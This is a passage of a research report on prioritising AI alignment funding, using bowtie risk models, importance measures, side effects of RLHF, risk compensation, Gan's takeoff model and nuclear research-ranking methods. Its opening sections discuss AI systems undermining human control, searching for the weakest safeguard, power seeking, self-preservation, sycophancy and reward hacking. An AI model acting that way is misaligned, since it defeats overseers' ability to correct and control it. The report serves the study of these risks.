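One objection is that present models may be better described as erratic. The older Claude model that Kutasov and colleagues tested misbehaved in 22% of cases on average, which does not look like the steady pursuit of a goal. The agents in the Hugging Face incident spent days on a check that did not exist. People can also lose control of a system that is not working against them. Barrett and colleagues distinguish active loss of control, in which a system undermines human control, from passive loss of control, in which people stop overseeing it properly.

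*A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) divides the risk into three factors: a misaligned motive, the capability to do harm, and the ability to keep going despite monitoring. A system that searched for the weakest safeguard would probably need all three. Some of the framework's motives, such as power seeking and self-preservation, could easily lead to such a search, while others, such as sycophancy (seeking approval at the expense of the truth), would be less likely to.

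If a system finds paths by chance, without comparing them, its choices stay roughly fixed when developers improve a safeguard, and the FV ranking is about right again. Even if it picked among the five paths with equal probability, halving the failure probability of either compute controls or scalable alignment would gain 3.7 percentage points, compared with 1.6 for the hardware failsafe (own calculation).

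The number of attempts matters too. If erratic systems make 20 independent attempts, four on each path, at least one succeeds 93% of the time. Halving the failure probability of scalable alignment lowers this only to 85%, and doing the same for the failsafe lowers it to 91% (own calculation). The ranking still matches FV, but no single improvement helps much. If the systems also share what they learn, as the agents in METR's investigation did, later attempts will concentrate on whatever has worked. A group of erratic systems could then behave much like one strategic system.

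A funder who is unsure which description is right can weight the first and last columns of the table by how likely each description is. Scalable alignment ranks above the hardware failsafe unless the chance that the system always takes the best path is more than about 52%. Compute controls rank above scalable alignment even if that chance is only 1%, because they do almost as well against an erratic system and still help against a strategic one (own calculations). More capable models may be better at comparing paths, which would favour the failsafe over time.

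The same weights give the value of finding out whether AI systems are strategic. Suppose there is a 30% chance that they are, and a funder can afford to improve either scalable alignment or the failsafe. Finding out first would be worth about 0.6 percentage points, because the funder would choose the failsafe if systems turned out to be strategic. If compute controls were also an option at the same cost, finding out would be worth less than 0.01 points, because compute controls are the best choice or very close to it in both cases (own calculation).

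## What if successful alignment research raises other risks?

A developer may deploy a model more widely because it seems safer, and the training method that made it safer may also have made it more capable. FV and RAW miss these side effects because an analyst calculates both measures by changing one safeguard's failure probability and holding every other value in the risk model fixed.

To include side effects, the analyst has to list every parameter that the research would change and add up the results:

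ΔR ≈ Σ BₖΔθₖ

Here θₖ can be a safeguard's failure probability or a threat's base probability, and Bₖ is its Birnbaum importance. A threat's B is the chance that every safeguard on its path fails. It is highest for malicious misuse, at 0.25 (own calculation). If research made misuse one percentage point more likely, it would have to lower the failure probability of scalable alignment by about two points to keep overall risk from rising.

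The sum is only approximate when two of the changes are on the same path, so the figures below come from recalculating the whole bowtie model.

### How large a side effect would cancel the benefit?

If it has no side effects, an alignment programme that lowers the probability that scalable alignment fails from 0.45 to 0.35 reduces risk by 1.3 percentage points, as calculated earlier. The table shows how large various side effects would have to be to cancel that benefit (own calculations).

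| What gets worse | Break-even rise |
|---|---|
| Base probabilities of all six threats | 12% of their present values |
| Base probabilities of recursive self-improvement and power seeking only | 40% of their present values |
| Base probability of malicious misuse only | 52%, from 0.10 to 0.152 |
| Failure probabilities of the other 10 safeguards | 2.4 percentage points each |

The last row is the most worrying. The bowtie modellers say containment controls work less well as AI systems become more capable, and the same is probably true of kill switches and interpretability tools. Nobody would notice a rise of 2.4 points, because it is much smaller than the modellers' uncertainty about each safeguard. Capability may have less effect on governance, licensing and compute controls. If those three stayed the same, the other seven would have to get worse by about 5 points each to have the same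 effect.

A much smaller side effect can change a ranking. A governance programme that lowered the failure probability of international governance from 0.55 to 0.45 would remove 0.8 points of risk. The alignment programme would rank below it if alignment work made each of the six threats just over 4% more likely (own calculation).

### Methods that make models more capable

Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, call these side effects "capabilities externalities". One of their examples is research on truthfulness. A model can become more truthful by being more honest, by judging its own confidence better, or by being right more often, and the last is a general capability improvement. They recommend that researchers measure how a method affects both safety and general capability, and try to improve the balance between them.

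However, better balance does not guarantee lower total risk. A funder still has to weigh the two effects against each other to find out whether risk falls, and can do so with the B values.

The best-documented case is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate a model's answers, and the developer trains the model to give answers that people would rate highly. Paul Christiano worked on RLHF at OpenAI as a step towards harder alignment problems. OpenAI later used it to train ChatGPT. In early 2023, Christiano defended the research in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*.

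Oliver Habryka replied that ChatGPT had done as much for AI capabilities as roughly $10 billion of investment, mostly because of RLHF. Christiano thought the free chat interface mattered more. He pointed out that OpenAI had trained one version of the underlying model with RLHF and another without it, and that the difference was modest. Habryka later cited Microsoft's Bing chatbot as evidence for his view. He considered it commercially unviable because it behaved so badly, and an outside observer had guessed that Microsoft trained it without RLHF.

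Habryka and Christiano disagreed less about the size of the effect than it first seemed. Habryka estimated total AI investment at $200–500 billion. Christiano accepted that ChatGPT might have added 2–5% to that, and guessed that not releasing ChatGPT would have delayed advanced AI by one to four weeks. Habryka thought this kind of money sped up advanced AI more than most AI investment did, and he also worried about a race between Google and Microsoft.

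Losing a few weeks of safety research would matter little in the bowtie model. If each year of research lowers every failure probability by one percentage point, losing four weeks would raise risk by about 0.05 points, and it would take nearly two lost years to cancel the 1.3-point reduction from better alignment techniques (own calculation). But if Habryka was right about the race, lost time is the wrong measure, because competition could also make developers less careful.

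Interpretability could have similar side effects. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a recent review, lists better training and more efficient use of models among the field's possible applications.

### Would the safety gain have happened anyway?

More capable models can also score better on safety benchmarks without any safety research. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) tested how often this happens. It combined the results of 12 ordinary benchmarks into one capability score for each of 26 chat models, then calculated each safety benchmark's correlation with that score. In the table, a positive correlation means that more capable models tend to look safer.

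| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long texts, for research on supervising AI | 89% |
| ETHICS | Knowledge of everyday moral norms | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers people prefer | 79% |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science, for research on supervising AI | 78% |
| Discrim-Eval | Avoiding bias in decisions such as loans | 33% |
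| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harm and power seeking in text games | −50% |
| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the user's preferred answer | −67% |

For comparison, the average correlation between capability benchmarks was about 68%. Several safety benchmarks therefore measured capability at least as well as benchmarks designed to do so. Ren and colleagues warn that a company could present a larger model as progress on safety.

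This affects how much credit a research programme deserves. Suppose the failure probability of scalable alignment would fall from 0.45 to 0.38 without the research as models improve, and the research lowers it further to 0.35. The research then removes only 0.4 points of risk, rather than the 1.3 it would remove if the probability had otherwise stayed at 0.45. If the probability would instead have risen to 0.50, as the sycophancy result might suggest, lowering it to 0.35 removes 1.9 points (own calculation).

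The correlations do not show that work on these benchmarks makes models more capable. Ren and colleagues argue that many methods for supervising advanced AI are repackaged capability research, partly because researchers test them on science question datasets such as GPQA. But a method that helps a weak judge check a strong model's answers could be useful even if the strong model gets no better at science.

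More recent work, which focuses more on what models do than on what they know, finds a weaker link between capability and safety. *PropensityBench* (2025) found a correlation of only about 0.10 between a model's general quality and its safety. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of failures in AI agents, also concludes that the two are only partly correlated, and reports that training for safe behaviour reduced vulnerability much more than general improvements in capability would predict. This is encouraging for funders because it suggests that safety research can achieve something that larger models would not.

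Other results suggest a negative link between capability and safety. *ForesightSafety Bench* (2026) compared 22 models and suggests that improving reasoning alone may erode safety. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) reports preliminary evidence from several benchmarks that more capable models misbehave more or are easier to attack. Of the 40 benchmarks it classifies by behaviour, 24 measure only safety, so they could not reveal a side effect on capability on their own.

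Part of the disagreement is about what "safe" means. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) points out that GPT-5 might count as less safe than GPT-2 just because it could help design a weapon and GPT-2 could not. In the bowtie model, that ability would raise the base probability of misuse, even if GPT-5 were better aligned than GPT-2.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, argue that many current alignment techniques plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, because an aligned system does what its user wants. They think this trade-off is avoidable in principle, and recommend robustness research, methods for controlling AI systems and, especially, good governance. The bowtie model, though, keeps the base probability of misuse at 0.10 however good alignment techniques become.

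### Safer-seeming models and wider deployment

Anthropic's release of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 shows how safeguards can lead to wider deployment. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), the company had judged that existing safeguards were insufficient for such a disruptive model, and only a handful of organisations could use it. Less than three months later, it released a public version with safeguards against hacking infrastructure and asking about sensitive biology. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* adds that the restricted programme had also grown in June, from about 50 organisations to roughly 200, and that the new model cost less than half as much as the earlier one.

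These safeguards mainly prevent misuse, but better alignment could have the same effect on deployment. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has written that companies avoid using AI in many high-stakes financial and safety-critical settings because nobody can fully set limits on its behaviour. He presents this as a reason to work on interpretability. If he is right, successful interpretability research would lead companies to use AI in those settings.

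If the threats grew in proportion to deployment, 12% more deployment would cancel the benefit of the alignment programme. Opening a model to the public increases its use by far more than 12%. But proportional growth is probably too pessimistic, since most extra users are harmless and a system that escaped control might need only one opportunity.

Wider deployment is clearly bad for a funder only if the developer accepts more risk than the funder does. In the earlier example, the developer accepts a risk of up to 12% and the funder up to 8%. The alignment programme would lower the risk from 12.4% to 11.2%, so the developer would deploy. The funder would be 3.2 points worse off, although the research worked as planned (own calculation).

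*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) gives an economic reason to expect safety and deployment to increase together. In its model, businesses that use AI pay some of the costs of unsafe behaviour, so a provider can charge them more for a safer system. The model leaves out catastrophic risks, so it does not show whether wider deployment would add more risk than the safety improvements remove.

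### Competitors and risk compensation

Economists and psychologists have long studied how people take more risks when they feel safer. *Alignment Backfire* (2026) gives the standard example, a 1975 study by Sam Peltzman that linked compulsory seat belts to more aggressive driving, which partly offset the belts' benefit. The effect could be stronger in AI because developers also compete with one another.

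*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states racing to deploy a risky technology. Each can wait until it understands the technology better, deploy a safer but weaker version, or deploy a more powerful one that is more likely to cause a disaster for both. A safety improvement makes every version less dangerous but also makes the powerful versions more attractive.

In a simplified example with invented numbers, a developer can choose a cautious version with a 5% risk of disaster or a fast version with a 20% risk. The developer will choose the fast version if doing so adds less than 10 percentage points of risk.

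| Effect of safety research | Risk of cautious version | Risk of fast version | Developer's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 20% | Cautious, 5% |
| Halves both risks | 2.5% | 10% | Fast, 10% |
| Cuts both risks to a fifth | 1% | 4% | Fast, 4% |

In this example, halving the risk of each version doubles the risk the developer takes. Research does harm if it divides both risks by a factor between 1.5 and 4, and helps otherwise. A developer willing to accept 20 extra points of risk would have chosen the fast version from the start, so any safety improvement would reduce the risk it takes.

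Stafford and colleagues find the same pattern in their full model. Once safety passes a certain level, further improvements always reduce total risk, and that level is lower when competitors are more hostile. Greater hostility never lowers the risk of disaster, but it leaves less room for risk compensation.

It is less clear how often research would increase total risk. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* describes a related model by Trager and others. The announcement says competition can cancel the whole benefit of a safety breakthrough, but that the case where total risk increases is "highly unlikely to apply in practice" because it requires two restrictive assumptions. If so, risk compensation would usually shrink a research direction's score without making it negative. Compensation that offset half the benefit would reduce the alignment programme's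 score from 1.3 points to 0.6.

RLHF shows how a method can spread to competitors. According to Habryka, when ChatGPT came out, the only other capabilities-focused lab with its own RLHF system was Anthropic, which had many former OpenAI employees. Other companies soon adopted the method. This presumably made their models better behaved, but it also made the companies stronger competitors.

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. Those who were behind were more likely to choose unsafe development, and participants also responded to their opponent's earlier choices. An alignment method that makes one company's models more useful might therefore lead its rivals to develop AI less safely. However, the participants were playing an idealised game, and the experiment did not test how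 people react when development becomes safer.

Rules could limit risk compensation, but only if they cover the right companies. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models a company that builds a general AI system and specialists who adapt it. In this model, weak safety rules that apply only to the specialists can backfire, while suitable standards for both the company and the specialists improve safety and performance. A funder worried about risk compensation might therefore get more from alignment research by also supporting standards that cover both groups.

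### The case for funding useful methods anyway

Christiano argued that other developers would have used RLHF sooner or later. If so, a funder should count only the effect of getting the capability gain earlier. Hendrycks and Mazeika use a related point to argue against safety researchers advancing capabilities. They say so many people already work on capabilities that safety researchers can wait to use what others produce. Both arguments imply that one safety project usually adds little to overall capability, but an unusually successful method may be an exception.

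Developers are also more likely to adopt a method that makes their models more useful. Suppose two methods would each lower the failure probability of scalable alignment to 0.35 if developers used them. One reduces performance and has a 10% chance of adoption, so its expected benefit is 0.1 points. The other improves performance and has an 80% chance of adoption, so its expected benefit is 1.0 points. If the second method has side effects only when developers adopt it, it is still the better choice unless those effects make all six threats more than about 10% more likely (own calculation).

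Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* gives another reason capability gains might help. A developer in a hurry may be willing to give up some usefulness for safety, and capability research can increase that amount. Redwood warns that this reasoning works poorly when developers are mainly responding to outside pressure.

More capable models may also speed up safety research. Kutasov and colleagues used Claude to write and revise the training data that made an older model behave better. If a side effect made all six threats 12% more likely, lowering the failure probability of each of the other 10 safeguards by 2.3 points would restore the alignment programme's full benefit (own calculation). This depends on safety researchers getting enough use out of the better models before the threats grow.

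The table shows what each view would mean for the alignment programme's score (own calculations with invented side effects).

| Assumed side effects | Net risk removed |
|---|---|
| None | 1.3 points |
| All six threats 2% more likely, because most of the capability gain would have come anyway | 1.1 points |
| Malicious misuse 20% more likely | 0.8 points |
| Recursive self-improvement and power seeking 20% more likely | 0.6 points |
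| All six threats 20% more likely | −0.9 points |
| All six threats 20% more likely, but faster safety research improves the other 10 safeguards by 3 points each | 0.9 points |

The programme is harmful under only one of these six views. But under three of them it would rank below the governance programme, in one case narrowly, if the governance programme had no side effects of its own.

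## What if the research pays off only for later, more capable models?

The bowtie model gives each safeguard one failure probability for the whole period to 2070, although in that time developers will repeatedly replace the AI systems it has to stop. If an analyst bases that probability on today's models, FV and RAW will reflect those models too, but the danger may come mostly from later ones. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, evhub (2025) considers most current language models "pretty well aligned" but is still very worried about future ones.

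Suppose AI passes through three capability levels, which carry 10%, 30% and 60% of the total risk. Research direction A produces results now, but they stop working on the most capable models. Direction B produces results too late for today's models, but they help with later ones. All the inputs in the table are invented.

| | Level 1 (today) | Level 2 | Level 3 | All levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
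| Share of total risk | 10% | 30% | 60% | 100% |
| Risk removed by A | 50% | 20% | 0% | 11% |
| Risk removed by B | 0% | 20% | 40% | 30% |

The last column weights each cut by the risk at that level, so A removes 0.5 × 10% + 0.2 × 30% = 11% of the total risk. B removes nearly three times as much, but a ranking based on today's level scores A at 50% and B at zero.

If the other two levels keep their ratio of one to three, B ranks first as long as the third level carries more than about 24% of the risk, well below the 60% assumed. B's ranking depends more on its chance of finishing in time. To match A, B needs at least a 37% chance of finishing in time if it has no effect when late (own calculations).

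### Ageing reactors and the timing of accidents

Nuclear engineers have a slower version of this problem, because reactor parts wear out. In *A New Class of Risk-Importance Measures to Support Reactor Aging Management*, Unwin, Lowry and Toyooka (2010) point out that ordinary risk assessments use fixed failure rates, which cannot show the effect of ageing. These assessments also include little about passive components, which may contribute more to risk as a plant gets older. They propose measures that use an existing risk model to help manage ageing, choose which inspection and monitoring techniques to improve, and set priorities for materials science research.

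This is probably the closest nuclear precedent for ranking research with importance measures. But Unwin and colleagues could draw on an NRC programme that had catalogued the expected effects of many kinds of degradation on many types of component. Nobody has a comparable catalogue of how AI safeguards weaken as models improve.

An analyst can let each failure probability vary with time and recalculate Birnbaum importance (B) for the date when the research would finish. Suppose the failure probability of scalable alignment techniques rises from 0.45 to 0.80 as models become more capable, and nothing else in the bowtie model changes. Total risk rises from 12.4% to 17.0%. The B of interpretability rises from 0.084 to 0.149, because interpretability shares two paths with the weakened safeguard, while the B of international governance stays at 0.081. Lowering the failure probability of either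 interpretability or governance by 0.10 would remove about 0.8 percentage points of risk today. Later, the same reduction would remove 1.5 points for interpretability and still 0.8 for governance (own calculation). A funder choosing between two five-year programmes should use the later figures.

Timing also matters within a single accident. Dynamic risk assessment simulates an accident as it unfolds, instead of only recording which parts work and which fail. In *Development of Importance Measures Reflecting the Risk Triplet* (2025), researchers in Japan used this approach to define three measures, for the timing, frequency and consequences of an accident. The frequency measure resembles RAW. The timing measure is:

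timing-based worth = expected time to the harm / expected time to the harm if the safeguard fails

They simulated 1.34 million ways in which a reactor could lose its electric power and release radioactive material. Losing the chance to restore power made a release about 72 times as frequent, and losing two emergency cooling systems made it 19 times as frequent. Restoring power would therefore rank higher by RAW. But the cooling systems had a timing-based worth of 1.66, so losing them would cut the time to release by about 40%, while losing the chance to restore power would hardly change it.

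The bowtie model cannot be used to value a delay of this kind. It gives only the chance of losing control by 2070, so a safeguard that postponed the loss from 2030 to 2040 would score nothing. But researchers could use those ten years to improve other safeguards. To value the delay, an analyst needs to know how much protection each month of research adds.

### Gan's model of safety knowledge

Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, put that quantity at the centre of a model published in November 2026. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, considers one AI company during a "takeoff period". It begins when AI can fully automate software engineering and ends when AI outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The model works as follows:

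1. **Compute:** The company divides its computing power among customers, capability research and safety research.
2. **Capability:** Capability, F, rises from 0 to 1. It rises faster when capability research gets more compute, and also when the models doing the research are stronger.
3. **Knowledge:** Safety research adds to a stock of knowledge, S, which protects every later model. How much a month of research adds depends on its productivity, which is unknown.
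4. **Hazard:** Each month carries some danger of an irreversible loss of control. Part of it comes from operating the current model and part from advancing to a stronger one. Knowledge reduces both parts by the same proportion.

In symbols, the hazard at any moment is:

λ = [h(F) + k(F) × speed of progress] × e^(−S)

Here h is the hazard per month of operating a model with capability F, and k is the hazard per unit of capability gained. Adding 0.69 to S halves the hazard. If H is the total hazard over the period, the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). Slowing down does not reduce the danger of each advance, and it adds months of exposure to existing models, so it helps only if researchers learn enough in that time to offset the added exposure.

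The formula also shows that a ranking should use the total hazard still to come instead of today's risk. A small addition to knowledge reduces all future hazard by the same fraction, so its value is proportional to that total. In Gan's main scenario, the hazard is only about 0.005 a month at the start, but the total is 1.386. An analyst who valued research by its effect on the first month would count about 0.3% of the benefit (own calculation).

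### The numbers in Gan's scenario

The AI Futures Project, a group that publishes forecasts of AI progress, judges that at full speed the takeoff period lasts 18 months and has a 75% probability of catastrophe. Half of all compute goes to capability research and 5% to safety research.

Much as in the example of A and B, the first third of the capability range carries 14% of the hazard, the second 28% and the last 58%. But progress accelerates, so the first third takes 12.8 months, the second 3.7 and the last 1.5 (own calculations from Gan's formulas). Research aimed at the most dangerous models could miss them entirely if it is six weeks late.

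Gan fitted the productivity of safety research to another judgment by the AI Futures Project, that a system of outside risk assessments and government limits would cut the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 40%. He treated that system as a 12-month pause at the start, with safety research continuing at its usual share, and calculated that each month would have to remove 8.3% of all later hazard. Nobody has measured this productivity in units of hazard, and the scenario is not evidence that safety research works this well, because the forecasters' judgment already assumes something similar.

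At the fitted productivity, putting all compute into safety research halves the hazard every 2.9 months. At the usual 5% share, halving it takes about eight months (own calculation). Twenty times the compute speeds up learning less than threefold, because Gan assumes that half of the usual learning needs no dedicated compute and that the rest has diminishing returns.

A regulator in the model promises that the hazard will never exceed about 0.049 a month and that no capability milestone will arrive more than a year late, since a rival might otherwise overtake the company. Without safety knowledge, operating the final model would create a hazard 57 times that ceiling. Reducing it to the ceiling takes 5.8 halvings, or 17.2 months of nothing but safety research at the fitted productivity. Including the year's delay, 30 months are available, so both promises can be kept. If research were half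 as productive, it would take about 34 months, and no policy could keep both promises (own calculation). Productivity must be at least 57% of the fitted value for both to be possible.

Under Gan's proposed policy of learning first, the company spends a year on safety research alone and then follows its original development path a year late. Compute quadruples in that year, so capability research needs only an eighth of the company's compute instead of half, and the company can put the rest into safety. The company keeps both promises if research productivity is at least 69% of the fitted value. The probability of catastrophe is 8% at that lower bound and 2% at the fitted value, compared with 75% if the company develops at full speed with the fitted productivity.

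A major drawback of the policy is that customers receive nothing for 30 months. The policy also depends on early knowledge remaining useful for much stronger models. If safety research produced no knowledge, slowing down could do harm. In that case, one of the rules Gan tested, which sets minimum shares of compute for customers and safety, would raise the probability of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points.

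The 75% is also much higher than most estimates. Gan cites a forecasting group that put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100 at 25%, and surveys of AI researchers with medians of 5–10%. A lower starting figure does not change the minimum productivity as long as the ceiling falls in proportion.

For a funder, the main limitation is that the model treats all safety research as a single stock. It can show whether more research is worth a delay, but it cannot rank direction A against direction B. Ranking them would require a separate estimate of how well each direction's results carry over to stronger models.

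### Where the compute comes from

A regulator might not be able to impose a year without customers. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, uses the same model to ask who should give up compute for safety research and when.

In the main case, customers may lose services worth 11.5% of what they would have received during the takeoff period, or about two months' worth. If the company spread this loss evenly, it could raise safety research from 5% of compute to about 15% without delaying any capability. Doing more of the extra research early works better, because early knowledge protects against more of the hazard and compute is worth less to customers before models improve. With this earlier schedule, the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% in a version with lower initial risk.

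Taking compute from capability research as well would lower the risk by less than one further percentage point among the rules Gan tested. The better source depends mainly on how much compute customers would get once the takeoff period ends. If they would get more than about 64% of all compute, delaying that point would be a large loss, so the compute for safety research should come from their share now. If they would get less, some of it should come from capability research.

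Most funders of alignment research don't control an AI company's compute. They can still use the argument for spending early, although not the exact percentages, which depend on the same forecasters' judgments.

### How soon will the later models arrive?

Several reports from November 2026 suggest that there may be little time for slow research. METR, which evaluates AI models, examined internal data at Anthropic and concluded that the company's AI progress was about twice as fast as its historical rate. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead et al., 2026) reports that METR would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times, and that it attributed perhaps 80% of the current acceleration to AI. Readers cannot check much of the reasoning because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence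 the investigators found most informative.

Lifland and colleagues, who work at the AI Futures Project, changed their forecasts mainly because of that assessment. Less than three months earlier, even the member of the group who expected the fastest progress gave only a 50% chance that AI would surpass the best human AI researchers before 2029. All of them now think this will probably happen in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028, when Gan's takeoff period ends.

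These forecasts can change the ranking of A and B. Suppose B would take until the end of 2027 and be useless if AI reached that point first. B would have a 35–65% chance of being ready in time, and its expected benefit would fall from 30% of total risk to between 10.5% and 19.5% (own calculation). At the low end, A ranks slightly higher, at 11%. If B needed until the end of 2028, A would probably be the better choice on these forecasts.

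METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the time a human expert needs for tasks that the model would have a 50% chance of completing. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that this horizon doubled every four months in METR's original plot, and that a November 2026 update found some capabilities still improving exponentially. If that rate held through a two-year research project, models could handle tasks 64 times as long at the end as at the start (own calculation).

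The trend in METR's time horizons is more certain than the individual horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the trend while allowing for uncertainty in how long people need for each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

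Success on METR's tasks may also be weaker evidence of real research ability than it seems. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons at an 80% success rate and finds that estimates based on METR's tasks are 33 times as long as those for actual work inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as those for work inside Google. METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear success criteria, unlike most real work. This is a reason to expect AI to take over research later than the benchmarks suggest, and so to give B more time.

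Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, takes METR's assessment as strong evidence that AI research will be automated soon, but only moderate evidence that rapid acceleration will follow, because a shortage of computing power for experiments could still slow progress. In Gan's scenario, rapid acceleration leaves just six weeks for the most dangerous third of the capability range. If progress were steadier, late research would have a much better chance of arriving in time.

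### Early research, late research and research by AI

Stronger models may make safety research more productive, which is a reason to wait. But knowledge gained late cannot reduce the danger that came before it. Gan compared the two effects by moving a 12-month pause for safety research to different points in the takeoff period. The table shows how much the pause lowers the 75% probability of catastrophe.

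| Productivity of research by the end | Early knowledge that still works at the end | Best month to start | Reduction if the pause starts at once | Reduction at the best time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as at the start | All | 0 | 60.2 points | 60.2 points |
| Three times as high | All | 0 | 59.8 points | 59.8 points |
| Same as at the start | Half | 2.1 | 44.4 points | 44.4 points |
| Three times as high | Half | 9.2 | 44.8 points | 47.9 points |

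Waiting brings a noticeable gain, about three points, only if research becomes more productive and early knowledge also loses value. The loss from fading knowledge is much larger, around 15 points, so a funder should probably care more about whether results will carry over to stronger models than about the exact date.

A pause can also start too late to keep monthly risk below a ceiling. With a ceiling of 0.15 and the assumptions in the last row, only pauses that start between months 13.5 and 15.8 work. Earlier pauses don't produce enough lasting knowledge, and later ones start after the risk has already passed the ceiling.

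The comparison is different for a small project that does not hold up development. A year-long pause at the start already removes about 89% of later hazard, so higher productivity can add little, but a small project has no such limit. In Gan's full-speed scenario, three quarters of the hazard is still ahead at month 15.1, so a project that delivered its results then would need to be only a third more productive to match one that delivered at the start. At month 16.5, it would need to be 1.7 times as productive (own calculations, assuming that early knowledge keeps its value). If AI can do research many times more cheaply by then, a funder could do better by saving some money for it. But the project would have to finish within weeks, and the AI doing the work would have to be trustworthy.

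AI may be able to take over some kinds of alignment research sooner than others. In *Three types of automated alignment work*, Cotton-Barratt (2026) distinguishes experiments, conceptual research and direct work to make a particular system more aligned. AI agents are already well suited to designing and running experiments. Deciding what to measure is often the hardest part, and Cotton-Barratt groups it with conceptual research, which relies more on judgment.

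Recent tests support this distinction. According to Newsroom America, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A funder who expects AI to take over experiments first could therefore spend more now on evaluations and conceptual work, and leave easily specified experiments until later. This would be a mistake if models' judgment improved as quickly as their coding has.

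Some alignment plans depend on AI doing research later. In an interview summarised in *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), Christiano said that better grading of models' work and fixes for reward hacking, where a model finds a loophole in how its trainers score it, should help for the next few generations of models. He did not think any single current approach had better than even odds of keeping superintelligence under control. The hope is that AI systems will find a solution as they become more capable. Lifland and colleagues are more pessimistic, saying companies are not on track to align an AI that surpasses the best human researchers.

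If AI systems will do the later research, short-lived methods like A become more valuable, because they help make those systems trustworthy. Suppose level 2 models carry out direction B, with a 50% chance that their work is sound. B would then remove 15% of total risk on average. If A raised that chance to 70%, A's contribution would rise from 11% to about 16%, slightly more than B's (own calculation with invented inputs).

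## How could a whole research portfolio be ranked instead?

When research direction A makes direction B more likely to work, the value of each depends on whether the other is funded, so a funder can't rank them by fixed individual values. It can instead compare sets of directions by estimating the expected risk after funding A, B or both, and then choose the affordable set with the lowest expected risk.

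### The nuclear regulator's guide to ranking research

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Formal Methods of Decision Analysis Applied to Prioritization of Research* (2003) is the nearest precedent. Robert Youngblood, one of the developers of Top Event Prevention Analysis, wrote it with three colleagues to help the regulator choose research on new types of reactor. It is a guide to methods and does not rank any actual projects.

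Youngblood and his colleagues treat ranking as a decision to choose some projects over others, so a funder has to state its objectives, list its options and predict the results of each. They also distinguish decisions about safety, such as how much power a reactor may produce, from decisions about which research to fund. The main purpose of the research is to improve the safety decisions.

In their example, a regulator has to set the maximum power of a reactor with a fixed emergency cooling system. More power produces more electricity, but it would also make the metal tubes around the fuel hotter in an accident, and they should stay below 2,200°F. A computer program predicts the temperature with some error. The larger the possible error, the lower the power a cautious regulator will allow.

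Suppose a reactor's highest safe power level is equally likely to be 90% or 100% of its design power (invented figures). A regulator who does not know which is right will allow 90%. If research settled the question, the regulator could allow 95% on average, so the research would be worth 5% of design power. It would be worth nothing if some other limit already kept the reactor at 85%. The amount the research is worth is again the value of information, which is the most any real study could be worth for that decision.

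The guide warns against building caution into the probabilities. An analyst who deliberately overstates the uncertainty may cause needless expense, and one who understates it may make the plant less safe. A cautious regulator should instead give accidents more weight when comparing them with the benefits of electricity. The bowtie modellers' narrow ranges would understate the uncertainty, with the same risk to safety.

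### Measures for programmes and for portfolios

For a single programme, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission guide suggests considering the value of information, the cost, the chance of technical success, and the chance that someone will use the results in time. Another measure is whether the work could lead to better options for later decisions. Youngblood and his colleagues admit that this is hard to judge in advance, but such options may be the main benefit of some basic research.

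Several of these measures can be combined in a score, which the guide takes from a National Academy report on research at the US Department of Energy:

score = chance of technical success × chance of adoption × saving / cost

For alignment research, a funder could replace the saving with the risk the work would remove if it succeeded and developers used it. Unlike FV, the score would favour a modest improvement that developers adopt over a brilliant one they ignore. But researchers can raise a project's chance of success by proposing something trivial. The guide therefore recommends leaving room for innovative work when choosing the portfolio.

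Some objectives apply only to the portfolio as a whole. It should cover the main safety issues, balance short-term and long-term work, keep expertise and test facilities available, and provide steady funding. A programme that receives double its budget one year and nothing the next has the same average funding as a steady one, but loses qualified staff in the years without funding.

A portfolio can also hedge by supporting two approaches to the same problem, as long as they are unlikely to fail together. Dung and Mai compared the conditions under which alignment techniques fail, which could help a funder judge which techniques would hedge one another.

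Youngblood and his colleagues conclude that choosing the highest-ranked projects will not usually produce the best portfolio if the funder assesses each project separately.

They describe their approach as a complement to the regulator's existing practice, which used Phenomena Identification and Ranking Tables. To make such a table, experts list the physical processes that could matter in an accident, then rate each one's importance and how well people understand it. Important processes that are poorly understood are natural candidates for research. A similar table for alignment might list ways a system could deceive its overseers. It would be quick to make but would not show what a study would cost or whether any decision depended on it.

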